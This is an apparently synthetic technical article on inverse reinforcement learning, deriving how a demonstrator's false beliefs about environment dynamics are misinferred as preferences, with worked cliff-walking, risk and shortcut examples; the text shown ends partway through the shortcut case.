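# How false beliefs about dynamics are misread as preferences by inverse reinforcement learning

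## How a reward learner reads behaviour, and where it assumes knowledge of the world

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving, and biologists have used it to study animals. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for wanting such a reward function. One is imitation, for which any reward function that produces the right behaviour will do. The other is to learn what the demonstrator (the person, animal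 or simulated agent under observation) really wants, in which case a wrong reward function is a failure even when it reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

A walker has two ways home. The short one runs along a cliff edge and is safe, but the walker believes the ground there is slippery and takes the long way nearly every evening. A reward learner, an algorithm that infers a reward function from behaviour or feedback, has a correct map of the area. If it also presumes that the walker knows what is on the map, it cannot explain the detour by fear of falling, so it has to infer that the walker likes long walks. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) give much the same example in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, and they call this presumption the matched-dynamics assumption.

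### The environment and the choice rule

IRL usually models the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (where the walker is), a set of actions (which way to step), dynamics T(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a,s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard IRL problem, the learner is given every part of the decision process except R, plus a record of what the demonstrator did.

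That record never determines R completely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as doubling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Other differences matter only in states that the demonstrator never visited. A false belief can exclude the true reward function from the candidates, which ambiguity alone does not do.

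To get from behaviour to reward, the learner also needs a rule for how people choose. Strict optimality is too brittle, since one careless step would contradict almost any sensible goal. Most methods therefore use some version of soft-optimal choice, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational choice: the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In the version that matters most for what follows, two equations define the values, and a third turns them into behaviour:

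Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s: the immediate reward plus the discounted continuation value, meaning the reward the demonstrator expects from the next state onward. The E is an average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under the dynamics. V(s) is the value of being in state s with all its actions still open. The log-sum-exp behaves like a softened maximum, so it lies close to the best Q when one action is far ahead and rises above it when several are about equally good. An action worth 1 unit more than another is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. (Skalse and Abate reserve the name "Boltzmann-rational" for a demonstrator who values actions as if all later choices will be perfect. In a one-step choice like the walker's,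 the two versions agree.)

In a numerical version of the walker example, with no discounting, getting home has a reward of 10, the effort of walking has a reward of −1 on the cliff path and −4 on the long path, and a fall has a reward of −50. In reality nobody falls, so the cliff path is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the long path 10 − 4 = 6. A soft-optimal walker who knew this would take the cliff path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. But this walker believes that the cliff path carries a 10% chance of falling and never getting home. Under that belief, the cliff path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3 and the long path is still worth 6, so the walker takes the long path about 95% of the time.

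A learner that plans with the true dynamics then has a problem. To make the long way 95% likely, it needs the long path to be worth 3 more than the cliff path, and the walker's actual reward function makes it worth 3 less. It has to find 6 units of reward somewhere. If only the reward for walking the long path is free to vary, that reward moves from −4 to +2, and the walker comes out as someone who enjoys the extra distance. Raising the penalty for a fall would achieve nothing, because under the true dynamics a fall has probability zero and its penalty never enters the sum. (The missing 6 is the gap between believed and true values, and the general formula for the distortion has the same shape.)

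### Where the dynamics enter the likelihood

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy IRL, which does this calculation at scale. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the most popular formulation of IRL. It models the demonstrator as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus for randomising between actions. The soft Bellman equations describe the solution to that problem exactly. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most likely.

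In practice, the algorithm starts from a guessed reward function, often a weighted sum of features such as distance walked or time spent near an edge. It solves the soft Bellman equations for that guess, calculates how much of each feature the resulting policy would accumulate, and compares the totals with the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator walked further than the policy does, the algorithm raises the weight on distance. It repeats these steps until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer prove that, for rewards of this weighted-sum form, matching the features and maximising the likelihood change the weights in the same direction.

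Maximum entropy IRL, an older related method that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still teaches, scores whole paths by their total reward. Gleave and Toyer warn against using it in stochastic environments, because there it models a demonstrator who favours gambles. That would make it a poor starting point for studying misjudged risk, since the method's own distortion would mix with the one under study.

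For one recorded path, setting aside a discount weight on later actions, the log-likelihood is

log P(path) = log I(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

where I(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. The dynamics appear in this expression twice. They are plain to see in the last sum, which covers what the world did after each action. Those terms are the same for every candidate reward function, so they have no influence on which one wins. The other appearance is inside π. The policy comes from Q, and Q contains an average over next states. That average concerns what the demonstrator expected the world to do.

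When the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are wrong, the last sum and Q should use different transition probabilities. The last sum should use the true dynamics T, because the real ground determines whether the walker slips, whatever the demonstrator believes. Q should use the internal dynamics T_H, which are the probabilities the demonstrator believes in and plans with. The standard method uses T in both. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) points out that earlier work took the T in the soft Bellman equation to be the dynamics of the real world. Its method first estimates T_H, then infers rewards.

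Ordinary data do not correct the substitution, because each recorded step contains only a state, an action and the state that actually followed. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the state the demonstrator expected is not recorded, so a learner can estimate T from such data to any precision and still have no information about T_H. The error may not show up as a bad fit either. The walker's actual behaviour is a possible policy in the real environment, so the feature totals can match perfectly even when the reward function is wrong. This may be tolerable for pure imitation in the same environment, since the copy makes the same needless detour and serves the walker's real goals about as well as the walker does. The error does harm when someone uses the inferred reward function in a different environment. A route planner that applied the +2 for long paths in a town without cliffs would send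 the walker on detours there too.

Setting T_H equal to T assumes that the demonstrator plans with the true dynamics. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans accept known dynamics as a reasonable assumption when an expert driver parks a car and a simulator can supply the physics. The assumption is weaker for less expert demonstrators, and weakest on the tasks where people most want help. Reddy and colleagues note that even people who know the true dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the full one takes too much computation, in which case T_H is the simpler model.

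The same assumption can enter when the learner works from people's judgements rather than their actions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who compares two short clips of a robot on a grid and wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, beside the treasure. The person therefore prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. One type of learner scores each step by how much it gains or loses compared with the best available action. If that learner models the grid correctly and assumes that the person does too, it infers a large reward at the left edge, where there is nothing the person wants.

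### Three false beliefs, and two things they are not

Most of the ways a demonstrator can be wrong about dynamics fall into three cases. The first is misjudged risk, where the demonstrator knows what might happen but is wrong about how likely it is. The walker overestimates the chance of a fall, and a driver on an icy road may underestimate the chance of a skid.

People who misjudge the controls are wrong about what an action does. Reddy and colleagues had people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. The players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. A learner that assumed they understood the physics would have to explain the crashes by assigning some reward to hitting the ground hard. Reddy and colleagues also cite a classic finding from cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how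 objects move, so these errors are not limited to unfamiliar games.

An unknown shortcut is a transition that is possible under T but has probability zero under T_H, such as an unlocked gate that the walker believes is locked. The person who believes the grid wraps around makes the reverse mistake and relies on a route that does not exist.

Soft-optimal choice allows for random error, but none of these is random. Random error makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, and it never makes the worse of two actions the more frequent one. Suppose the learner keeps the walker's true reward function and raises the noise level. The long path, which is worse under the true dynamics, becomes more common, but its share can only approach 50%, so no amount of noise produces 95%. More evenings of data only make the learner more certain that the walker likes long walks, because the false belief favours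 the long path each time. In longer tasks, where a false belief affects only some of the decisions, a learner with an adjustable noise level may attribute part of the behaviour to random error and change the reward function less, which reduces its error about the demonstrator but does not remove it.

A false belief about the present state is harder to separate from a false belief about dynamics. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person has full information might conclude that they wanted a walk. The person understands how streets and cafes work but doesn't know that this cafe is closed. Arriving at the locked door corrects that error, whereas a walker who avoids the cliff path never gets the evidence that would correct a false belief about slipping. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since one could treat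 "the cafe will serve me if I go" as a belief about dynamics. In another of their examples, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works (false dynamics), they may have picked up the wrong bottle (a false belief about the state), or they may like the side effects (a real preference). The action is the same in each case, but a learner should infer a preference for the drug only in the last.

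### Who noticed, and what could settle it

Reddy and colleagues trace earlier attempts to infer people's internal models of dynamics to work on brain-machine interfaces (Golub and colleagues, 2013) and on educational games, where researchers inferred a student's misunderstandings from the student's moves (Rafferty and colleagues, 2015). In IRL, Herman and colleagues wrote separate terms for the demonstrator's beliefs in 2016, but then constrained them to equal the real dynamics. Yet in 2026 Shaheen and colleagues wrote that reward-learning researchers often do not recognise that they make the matched-dynamics assumption, and that its consequences in multi-step tasks were still largely a hypothesis.

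Different kinds of evidence test different parts of that hypothesis. Theorems can establish whether a wrong T is able to change which behaviour scores best under the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove such a result for all the standard choice rules, but it concerns exact agreement and leaves open how bad a small error is. In a simulation, the researcher sets both the reward and the false belief and so can measure the error exactly, but the belief is invented rather than observed. Experiments that hold people's goals fixed and change their beliefs about the environment test the more basic assumption that their choices and feedback follow T_H. Recorded behaviour comes from people and animals with their own goals and naturally occurring false beliefs, but researchers don't know the true reward function and so can't check the inferred one against it.

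## What reward the learner infers: a derivation

The subtraction behind the walker's missing 6 units works for tasks of any length. The derivation below starts from the definitions, but one substitution into a theorem that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the same formula. Herman and colleagues had already warned in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) that a wrong transition model can make the reward estimate wrong.

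### The algebra

Suppose first that the reward R(s,a) depends only on the state and the action. The demonstrator plans with the internal dynamics T_H, so the demonstrator's values satisfy

Q_H(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E_{T_H}[V_H(s′)]

where the subscript on E shows which probabilities the average uses. V_H and the demonstrator's policy π_H follow from Q_H by the same equations as before.

The learner has seen enough behaviour to know π_H exactly. It wants a reward R̂ that makes π_H soft-optimal under the true dynamics T, so its own values must satisfy Q̂(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ E_T[V̂(s′)]. One way to get the right action probabilities is to keep the demonstrator's values and set Q̂ = Q_H. Then V̂ = V_H as well, since V depends on Q alone, and the policy matches because it depends only on Q and V. That leaves one equation with one unknown:

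R̂(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) − γ E_T[V_H(s′)]

Putting in the demonstrator's own equation for Q_H gives

R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ ( E_{T_H}[V_H(s′)] − E_T[V_H(s′)] )

The learner therefore infers the true reward plus an error, which equals the continuation value the person expected after the action minus the continuation value under the true dynamics. Both continuation values are averages of V_H, the person's own valuation of the next states, so they differ only in the probabilities used.

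The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers every reward on state-action pairs that fits. With the noise level set to 1, it states that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v on states, exactly one reward has v as its value function and that policy as its soft-optimal policy:

log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E_T[v(s′)]

Choosing v = V_H produces the formula above.

If the reward also depends on the next state, a false belief distorts the expected immediate reward too, so R + γV_H replaces γV_H in both averages. For example, the walker expected 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from the end of the cliff path, but the true dynamics give 10. The false term is therefore −6, which lowers the path's total worth from 9 to 3.

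Other rewards fit as well as this R̂ because of potential shaping. If each state s has a number φ(s), adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward at every step changes the discounted total of any endless path by −φ(s₀), which no action can affect. For n states and k actions, Cao and colleagues count nk entries in the reward but only n(k − 1) independent numbers in the policy, which leaves n numbers free.

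In the walker example, the formula subtracts 6 from the cliff path, whereas the calculation in the previous section added 6 to the long path. Adding 6 to both paths turns the first answer into the second, so we can't tell from the walker's behaviour on these two paths whether it dislikes the cliff path or likes the long one.

Potential shaping can't recover the true reward, though. If R were among the rewards that fit, π_H would be soft-optimal for R under T, so a person with correct beliefs would have behaved in exactly the same way. Therefore, if a false belief changes even one action probability, the true reward is not among the candidates, however the learner chooses between them.

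### Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward

A paper on a neighbouring problem comes close to this result. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang want a robot to act as an onlooker expects, even when the onlooker misunderstands how the robot moves. One of their examples is a drone in a strong wind that the onlooker doesn't know about. They define a surrogate reward

u_H = log T_H(s′|s,a) + log π_H(a|s)

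which is the log-probability that the onlooker would give to each step. They argue that it is the only reward whose sum along a path, once exponentiated, reproduces the onlooker's expectations about whole paths. The robot can learn it by asking people which of two clips they find more expected.

Both results contain the term log π_H. Setting v = 0 in the theorem of Cao and colleagues gives log π_H as a reward that explains the behaviour, and it differs from R̂ only by shaping. The surrogate also adds log T_H, which penalises steps the person thinks unlikely, and the penalty is infinite for a step the person thinks impossible. A planner that maximised u_H alone would therefore never go through the gate that the walker wrongly believes is locked, whatever lay behind it, whereas R̂ puts only a finite penalty on the gate. The two rewards agree, up to shaping, in a deterministic world that the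 person understands, because log T_H is then zero at every step.

The idea behind the distortion formula appears in Gong's thesis, *What Do You Want Me To Do?* (2022), although Gong and Zhang's proposition is not the formula itself. Gong writes that a reward learned from human feedback mixes the person's objectives with their beliefs about the dynamics, and calls it a "biased" version of the objectives. This mixture is useful in the drone problem, because a robot has to account for an onlooker's false beliefs to look sensible to them. But it is a mistake to read the learned reward as a record of what the person wants.

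### Where the false term sits and which way it points

The false term is zero wherever T_H and T agree. In the version of R̂ derived above, it therefore appears only at the step the person is wrong about, even if their behaviour changes much earlier. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that a bridge across town has closed will turn left instead of right at the end of the driveway, but the false penalty is on crossing the bridge.

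The size of the false term depends on the stakes as well as on the belief. If the person values all the possible next states equally, the false term is zero however wrong they are about the probabilities. If one outcome is 1,000 units worse than the others, a belief about its probability that is off by one percentage point creates a false term of about 10, which at this noise level is enough to make a good action look terrible.

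The sign depends on whether the demonstrator expected too much or too little. In the table, "apparent aversion" means that the learner infers a penalty the demonstrator does not hold, or holds less strongly. "Spurious goal" means that the learner infers a reward at a place or outcome the demonstrator was not aiming for.

| False belief | Where the false term sits | Sign | Preference it resembles |
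|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated danger | The action the person thinks is risky | Negative | Apparent aversion to the action or the place, or a liking for the detour |
| Underestimated danger | The action that is riskier than the person thinks | Positive | A taste for risk, or indifference to the accident |
| Misjudged controls | Every action whose effect the person gets wrong | Positive where the person expects too much of the action, negative where too little | A liking for certain control inputs, or a spurious goal where those inputs really lead |
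| Unknown shortcut | The action that would open the shortcut | Negative | Apparent aversion to the shortcut, or a liking for the long way round |

The signs for danger assume that the person regards the accident as worse than the alternative. The sign for the shortcut assumes that the person would value being on the far side of the gate more than the near side. An imaginary shortcut reverses that sign, because the person takes an action expecting a gain that never comes. In Marklund and Van Roy's wrap-around grid, for example, the learner infers a spurious goal at the left edge.

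Misjudged controls are the messiest case, since one mistake can affect nearly every action in every state. Someone who thinks a thruster is stronger than it is will overvalue firing it when speed is dangerous, and may undervalue firing it when they need a gentle push. The false term can then change sign from state to state, so no single preference will describe it.

Exaggerating a path's danger and not knowing that it is a shortcut can both make the learner infer a false penalty for taking it. The formula multiplies the error in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value and adds up the results, so quite different beliefs can give the same total. The walker's −6 came from believing there was a 10% chance of a −50 fall. A second walker might have no fear of falling but believe there was a 60% chance that the cliff path would be closed, leaving them out all night (worth 0, say). This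 walker would also expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 and produce the same −6. A third walker, with correct beliefs but a dislike of cliffs worth 6 units, would produce it too. From choices between these two paths alone, a learner cannot tell the three walkers apart.

### What the reward class does to the error

Learners search only the reward functions that their designers allow, which are called the reward class. The choice of class has a large effect on what the error looks like.

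A reward on state-action pairs has a separate entry for each action in each state, so it can account for the gap exactly. The inferred policy then matches the demonstrator's, and the learner cannot detect the error from the likelihood.

If the reward can also depend on the next state, even more rewards fit the same behaviour. Only the reward's average over next states under T affects behaviour, so the learner can assign the walker's −6 to setting out along the cliff or to reaching home that way. It can also assign any value to a fall, because falls never happen under T. Cao and colleagues leave such rewards aside. Skalse and Abate (2024) include them in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and argue that this reveals structure that the simpler analysis misses.

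Rewards on states alone are more restrictive. Suppose a hiker wrongly believes that a stile is dangerous and walks round by the road to reach the same field. The error is about an action, climbing the stile, but the learner can only reward or penalise places. A penalty on the field would count against the road route too, since both routes end there. The learner therefore has to reward the road, and infers that the hiker enjoys walking on it. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observers can recover a state-only reward from behaviour, so restricting rewards to a narrow class can remove much of the ambiguity. But those conditions assume that the demonstrator planned with the learner's T, so they do not address the false term.

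Most practical learners restrict the reward further, to a weighted sum of a few features. If the features are distance and nearness to an edge, the learner can explain the walker's choices with a negative weight on edges, a positive weight on distance, or some of each. If distance is the only feature, its weight must account for the whole error. In longer tasks there are usually more decisions than features, and no set of weights will fit them all. Feature matching then raises the weight on any feature the demonstrator collected more of than the model predicts, whether or not the demonstrator cares about it. If the cliff paths in the data are scenic and empty, the walker may seem to dislike scenery and enjoy crowds. The same effect in regression is called omitted-variable bias. The model leaves out the real cause, so the coefficient of a variable correlated with that cause absorbs its effect.

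The learner can even infer the opposite of what the person wants. Gong simulated a person who believed that a robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped, and restricted the reward to a function of how close the robot was to a good corner and a bad corner of a grid. Learners that used the true dynamics converged on the reverse of the person's real preferences. Because the reward could not depend on commands, reversing the preferences was the only way to explain why the person kept sending the robot the wrong way. A reward on state-action pairs could have explained the same behavior as a preference for the "up" command in certain places.

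A narrow class of reward functions leaves some behaviour unexplained, which a researcher may notice. A richer class fits better because it can absorb the false term. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application of IRL that they know of, which estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips with a function of 360 million parameters. A function that large may well be able to represent a mistaken belief that many drivers share about one junction. In a model with only a handful of weights for traffic, hills and scenery, the effect of that belief would have to be attributed to one of those features.

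A poor fit is more likely when the learner and the demonstrator face different real dynamics. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), Viano and colleagues study an expert who plans and acts correctly in one environment while the learner works in another. The derivation above still holds, with the expert's dynamics in place of T_H. But the learner is given how often the expert visits each state, and there may be no policy in the learner's environment that matches those frequencies. A false belief alone never makes them impossible to match, because the person acts in the environment that the learner models.

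### Why the error shows on transfer

In the original environment, a planner that uses R̂ computes R̂(s,a) + γ E_T[V_H(s′)]. The average under T cancels the one subtracted in the formula for R̂, which leaves Q_H, so the planner behaves just like the demonstrator. Transfer means using the inferred reward in a different environment from the one where the behaviour was seen. There the planner adds an average under new dynamics T′, which doesn't cancel the subtracted one, so the false term stays in the sum as if the person cared about it.

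Gong gives the example of a waterproof delivery robot on a campus. A user who wrongly thinks that rain will damage the robot prefers it to take covered routes when it rains. The robot may then learn that covered routes are good in themselves and take them in sunshine too, when even the user would see no reason to.

The inferred reward can also fail in the world the person believed in. Suppose the walker moves to a town where the cliff path really carries a 10% chance of a fall, and someone corrects the value of a fall to −50. A planner using the true reward would take the cliff path on about one evening in 21. A planner using the inferred reward would take it on about one evening in 8,000, because it counts the danger twice, once in the new dynamics and once in the −6 left over from the old false belief.

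Several rewards fit the data equally well, and the one the learner chooses determines where it fails in new settings. A penalty on cliff paths does no harm in a town without cliffs, where a reward for long walks would, but it wrongly discourages taking a safe cliff path elsewhere. Because the original data can't separate the two, the designer's choice of features may decide between them without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

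A change of goal alone can expose the error, even if the environment and the belief stay the same. The false term contains V_H, which depends on the person's goal, whereas a real dislike of cliffs would stay the same size when the goal changed. For example, a walker on a trivial errand who could easily turn back has less to lose from a blocked path than one who has to get home, so the same belief produces a smaller apparent aversion.

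An inferred reward can also predict what people do and still be a poor guide to helping them. If the walker thinks that all cliff paths are slippery, they will still believe it in the next town, so a learner that has inferred a dislike of cliff paths may predict their route there rather well. It would still be wrong to plan the walker's route on that basis, since they would be better off on the short path. The prediction would also fail if somebody told the walker the truth.

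Economists have long worried about a version of this problem. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which holds that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model fitted to old behaviour can mislead about a new policy. The standard remedy is to estimate the preferences underlying the behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that economists do this with dynamic discrete choice models, which lead to the same choice probabilities and smoothed Bellman equations as IRL. The two also describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest new-car taxes, then simulated lower taxes that had little historical precedent.

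That remedy works only if the estimated preferences stay the same when the policy changes, and the part that comes from false beliefs may not. If Danish buyers had overestimated how fast a new car loses its value, a model that assumed they knew the true rate would have estimated a dislike of new cars and applied it in every simulated tax regime. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the demonstrator planned with the actual dynamics of each environment, so a second environment helps only to the extent that the learner knows what the demonstrator believes about both.

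## Worked navigation cases: exaggerated danger, underestimated danger and an unknown shortcut

The beliefs and the stakes determine the size of the false term, but its form depends on which parameters of the reward function the learner can change. Three route choices illustrate this. In each, a person chooses once between two options, soft-optimally and without discounting. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100. All the step penalties apply even after a fall, because the person still has to get home. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same penalties in Cliff Walking, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns beside a drop. Shaheen and colleagues also used them for the maps in their cliff-walking experiment.

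### Exaggerated danger

The cliff route takes 4 steps and the safe route takes 8. The true chance of a fall on the cliff route is 0.01, but the person believes it is 0.10. They value the cliff route at −4 − 0.10 × 100 = −14 and the safe route at −8, so they take the safe route with odds of e⁶ to 1, or about 403 to 1. Someone with the same reward function and correct beliefs would value the cliff route at −5 and take it with odds of about 20 to 1.

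A learner that plans with the true chance has to make the cliff route worth −14 too. Suppose its designer has fixed the cost of a step and left only the cost of a fall, F, open. Then −4 − 0.01F = −14, so F = 1,000. The person seems to dread falling ten times as much as they do, because they think it ten times as likely as it is. The same algebra gives a general ratio rule:

inferred cost = true cost × (believed chance ÷ true chance)

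This is the distortion formula in another form. The person expects to lose an average of 10 per trip to falls but would really lose 1, so the false term is −9. The learner can only attribute that −9 to falls, which happen once in 100 trips, so it has to add 900 to the penalty for a fall. The rarer falls really are, the more it has to add, and if their true chance is zero, no penalty can produce the −9.

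Suppose the designer fixes the penalty for falling at its correct value of 100 and lets the learner add a penalty for walking along a cliff edge. The route is worth −5 without the edge penalty and must be worth −14 with it, so the edge penalty is 9. This reward function describes someone with an ordinary fear of falling who also dislikes edges.

Both reward functions give the cliff route a value of −14, so the original data favour neither, but they lead to different choices on transfer. The table gives the longest detour, in extra steps, that a planner using each reward function would accept to avoid a cliff path.

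| True chance of a fall on the new path | Person's real costs | Inferred fall cost of 1,000 | Inferred edge penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fenced edge) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 19 |

At the original risk, both planners accept detours of up to 10 extra steps, though the person's real costs justify only 1. If somebody fences the edge, the planner with the inflated fall cost takes the cliff route with odds of about 55 to 1, as the person would once they trusted the fence. The planner with the edge penalty still avoids that route, with odds of about 148 to 1. On paths more dangerous than the original, the inflated fall cost produces the larger error, because its error grows with the risk while the edge penalty's error stays at 9 steps.

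The two errors also affect different decisions. A fall cost of 1,000 applies to every kind of fall. If a ladder saves 10 steps and carries a 2% chance of a fall, the expected loss under the person's real costs is 2, so climbing is worthwhile. A planner with the inflated cost calculates an expected loss of 20 and walks round. The edge penalty has no effect on ladders, but its effect on other paths depends on how the designer measures edges. If the feature counts squares next to the drop and the original route crosses three of them, the learner infers a penalty of 3 per square, and a path with six such squares gets twice the total penalty of the original route.

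A record that covers several cliffs can be hard to fit with a single fall penalty. Suppose the same person also walks past a second cliff, where the true chance of falling is 0.02 and they believe it is 0.05. The ratio rule gives a fall penalty of 250 there and 1,000 at the original cliff. No single value fits both, so the learner has to choose a compromise that explains neither well. A learner with a separate penalty for each cliff would fit the record exactly, and the fit would give no sign that the person's beliefs were false.

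### Other explanations for the same detour

Risk aversion, like a false belief about danger, can lead a person to take a longer route. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on a slippery version of Cliff Walking with a penalty of 30 for falling. A risk-neutral agent favoured the short route beside the drop, where slips were rare but dangerous. Strongly risk-averse agents favoured safer routes further away, though not because of any false belief about the dynamics.

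Risk aversion can also produce an effect of the same size. With exponential utility, a person minimises the average of e^(θ × cost), where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. At θ of about 0.039, a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 10 for certain. A person with correct beliefs and this level of risk aversion would also value the cliff route at −14 and take the detour with the same probability. This person's caution is a real preference, so a helper who wanted to respect it should keep it.

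Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, offers another explanation. In that theory, people don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Someone can know that the chance of a fall is 1% and still weigh it as if it were 10%. The ratio rule then applies unchanged, with the weight in place of the believed chance. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested learners in a simulated robot navigation task with uncertain outcomes, where some teachers chose by expected utility and others followed prospect theory. A learner that assumed expected-utility choice recovered better rewards from teachers who chose that way, and a learner that modelled prospect theory did better with teachers who followed it. None of the simulated teachers held false beliefs. If a population included both people who misjudge chances and people who misweigh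 them, a learner that allowed only for misweighing would presumably treat everyone's caution as an attitude to risk.

The false belief can also be about the agent rather than the ground. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an agent's behaviour and a learner infers a reward function from their judgements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) considers a rater who compares a short path near a cliff with a longer, safer one. If the trained agent would continue past the end of the short path and drive off the cliff, the rater should prefer the long path despite the extra travel time. A preference for the long path can therefore express doubts about the agent's driving. If the rater thinks the agent has a 10% chance of going over, and the learner knows the chance is 1% and assumes the rater knows it too, the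 learner again infers a penalty of 1,000 for falling.

### Underestimated danger

With the two chances swapped, the true chance of a fall is 0.10 and the person believes it is 0.01. They value the cliff route at −5 and take it with odds of about 20 to 1, although its true value to them is −14. The learner solves −4 − 0.10F = −5 and infers a fall penalty of 10, so the person seems to regard a fall as no worse than walking ten steps. If the fall penalty is fixed at 100 and the edge term is fitted instead, the learner infers a bonus of 9 for walking along the edge, which looks like thrill-seeking.

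On the original cliff, either kind of error can make the planner lose up to 9 more than necessary by the person's own standards. If the person exaggerated the danger, the planner may walk nearly 10 extra steps to avoid an expected loss of 1. If the person underestimated it, the planner may accept an expected loss of 10 to save little more than 1 step. The loss in this second case comes from falls. For example, a planner with a fall penalty of 10 would accept a 50% chance of falling to save 6 steps.

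Experience corrects an underestimated danger much faster than an exaggerated one. The person who underestimates the cliff will fall about twice in 20 evenings, and should start to have doubts. The person who exaggerates the danger takes the cliff route about once in 404 evenings, and even then a safe trip teaches them little, because they expected to get across safely nine times out of ten. Long records of settled behaviour should therefore contain more exaggerated dangers than underestimated ones, at least where the accident is survivable and obvious. If a person falls and returns to the same path the next day, the learner will treat this as further evidence that falls hardly matter to them, because it cannot represent someone who put the fall down to bad luck.

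Overconfidence can inflate a goal in the same way. Suppose a person can try for a goal worth 3 or take a safe prize worth 1, and the routes are equally long, so their length doesn't affect the choice. The attempt succeeds half the time, but the person believes it succeeds 80% of the time. They therefore value the attempt at 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and choose it over the prize with odds of about 4 to 1. If the prize's value is fixed at 1, a learner that assumes the true 50% success rate infers a goal worth 2.4 / 0.5 = 4.8. If the goal's value is fixed at 3 instead, the learner infers that the prize is worth only 0.1, so the person appears almost indifferent to a prize they actually value at 1.

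The rewards in this example come from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The paper's simulated demonstrators cross small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava squares that trap anyone who lands on them. On 30% of moves, the demonstrators go in a different direction from the one they chose, and they underestimate how often this happens. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate one's control over chance events the illusion of control.

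Slip rates of this size lead to roughly the chances used above. If a slip would be fatal on two of the moves to the goal, and 30% of moves go wrong, the true chance of success is 0.7² = 0.49. A person who thinks that only 10% of moves go wrong expects 0.9² = 0.81. The inferred goal value grows with the number of dangerous moves, even though the person is no more wrong about any single move. Under the ratio rule, it is about 10.5 with five such moves and about 37 with ten. When the person exaggerates the danger of falling, a longer route instead lowers the inferred fall cost. If the believed and true chances of falling are 10% and 1% per step, ten steps along the edge give totals of about 65% and 10%, and the inferred fall cost drops from 1,000 to about 680.

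Limiting the range of rewards the learner searches can hide part of the error. Hong and colleagues let the learner consider only goal values between 1 and 4. In the two-option example above, that learner would stop at 4 and appear to be wrong by 1 instead of 1.8. It would also predict that the person tries for the goal 73% of the time, instead of the actual 80%. Whether the limit mattered in the published grids depends on their layout, which is more complicated than a single choice. But studies of how far a false belief can shift an inferred reward should check that the best-fitting value isn't at the edge of the range.

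### An unknown shortcut

A door leads home in 3 steps, but the person always walks a corridor that takes 9. The learner's inference depends on exactly what the person doesn't know.

Perhaps the person has noticed the door but thinks it is only painted on, so that pushing it would waste a step and they would still have to walk the corridor. They value pushing the door at −1 − 9 = −10 and the corridor at −9. The door is actually worth −3, so the learner needs a penalty of 7 on using it to match the person's value of −10. Such a strong dislike of doors would be unusual, but the learner has no more plausible explanation available.

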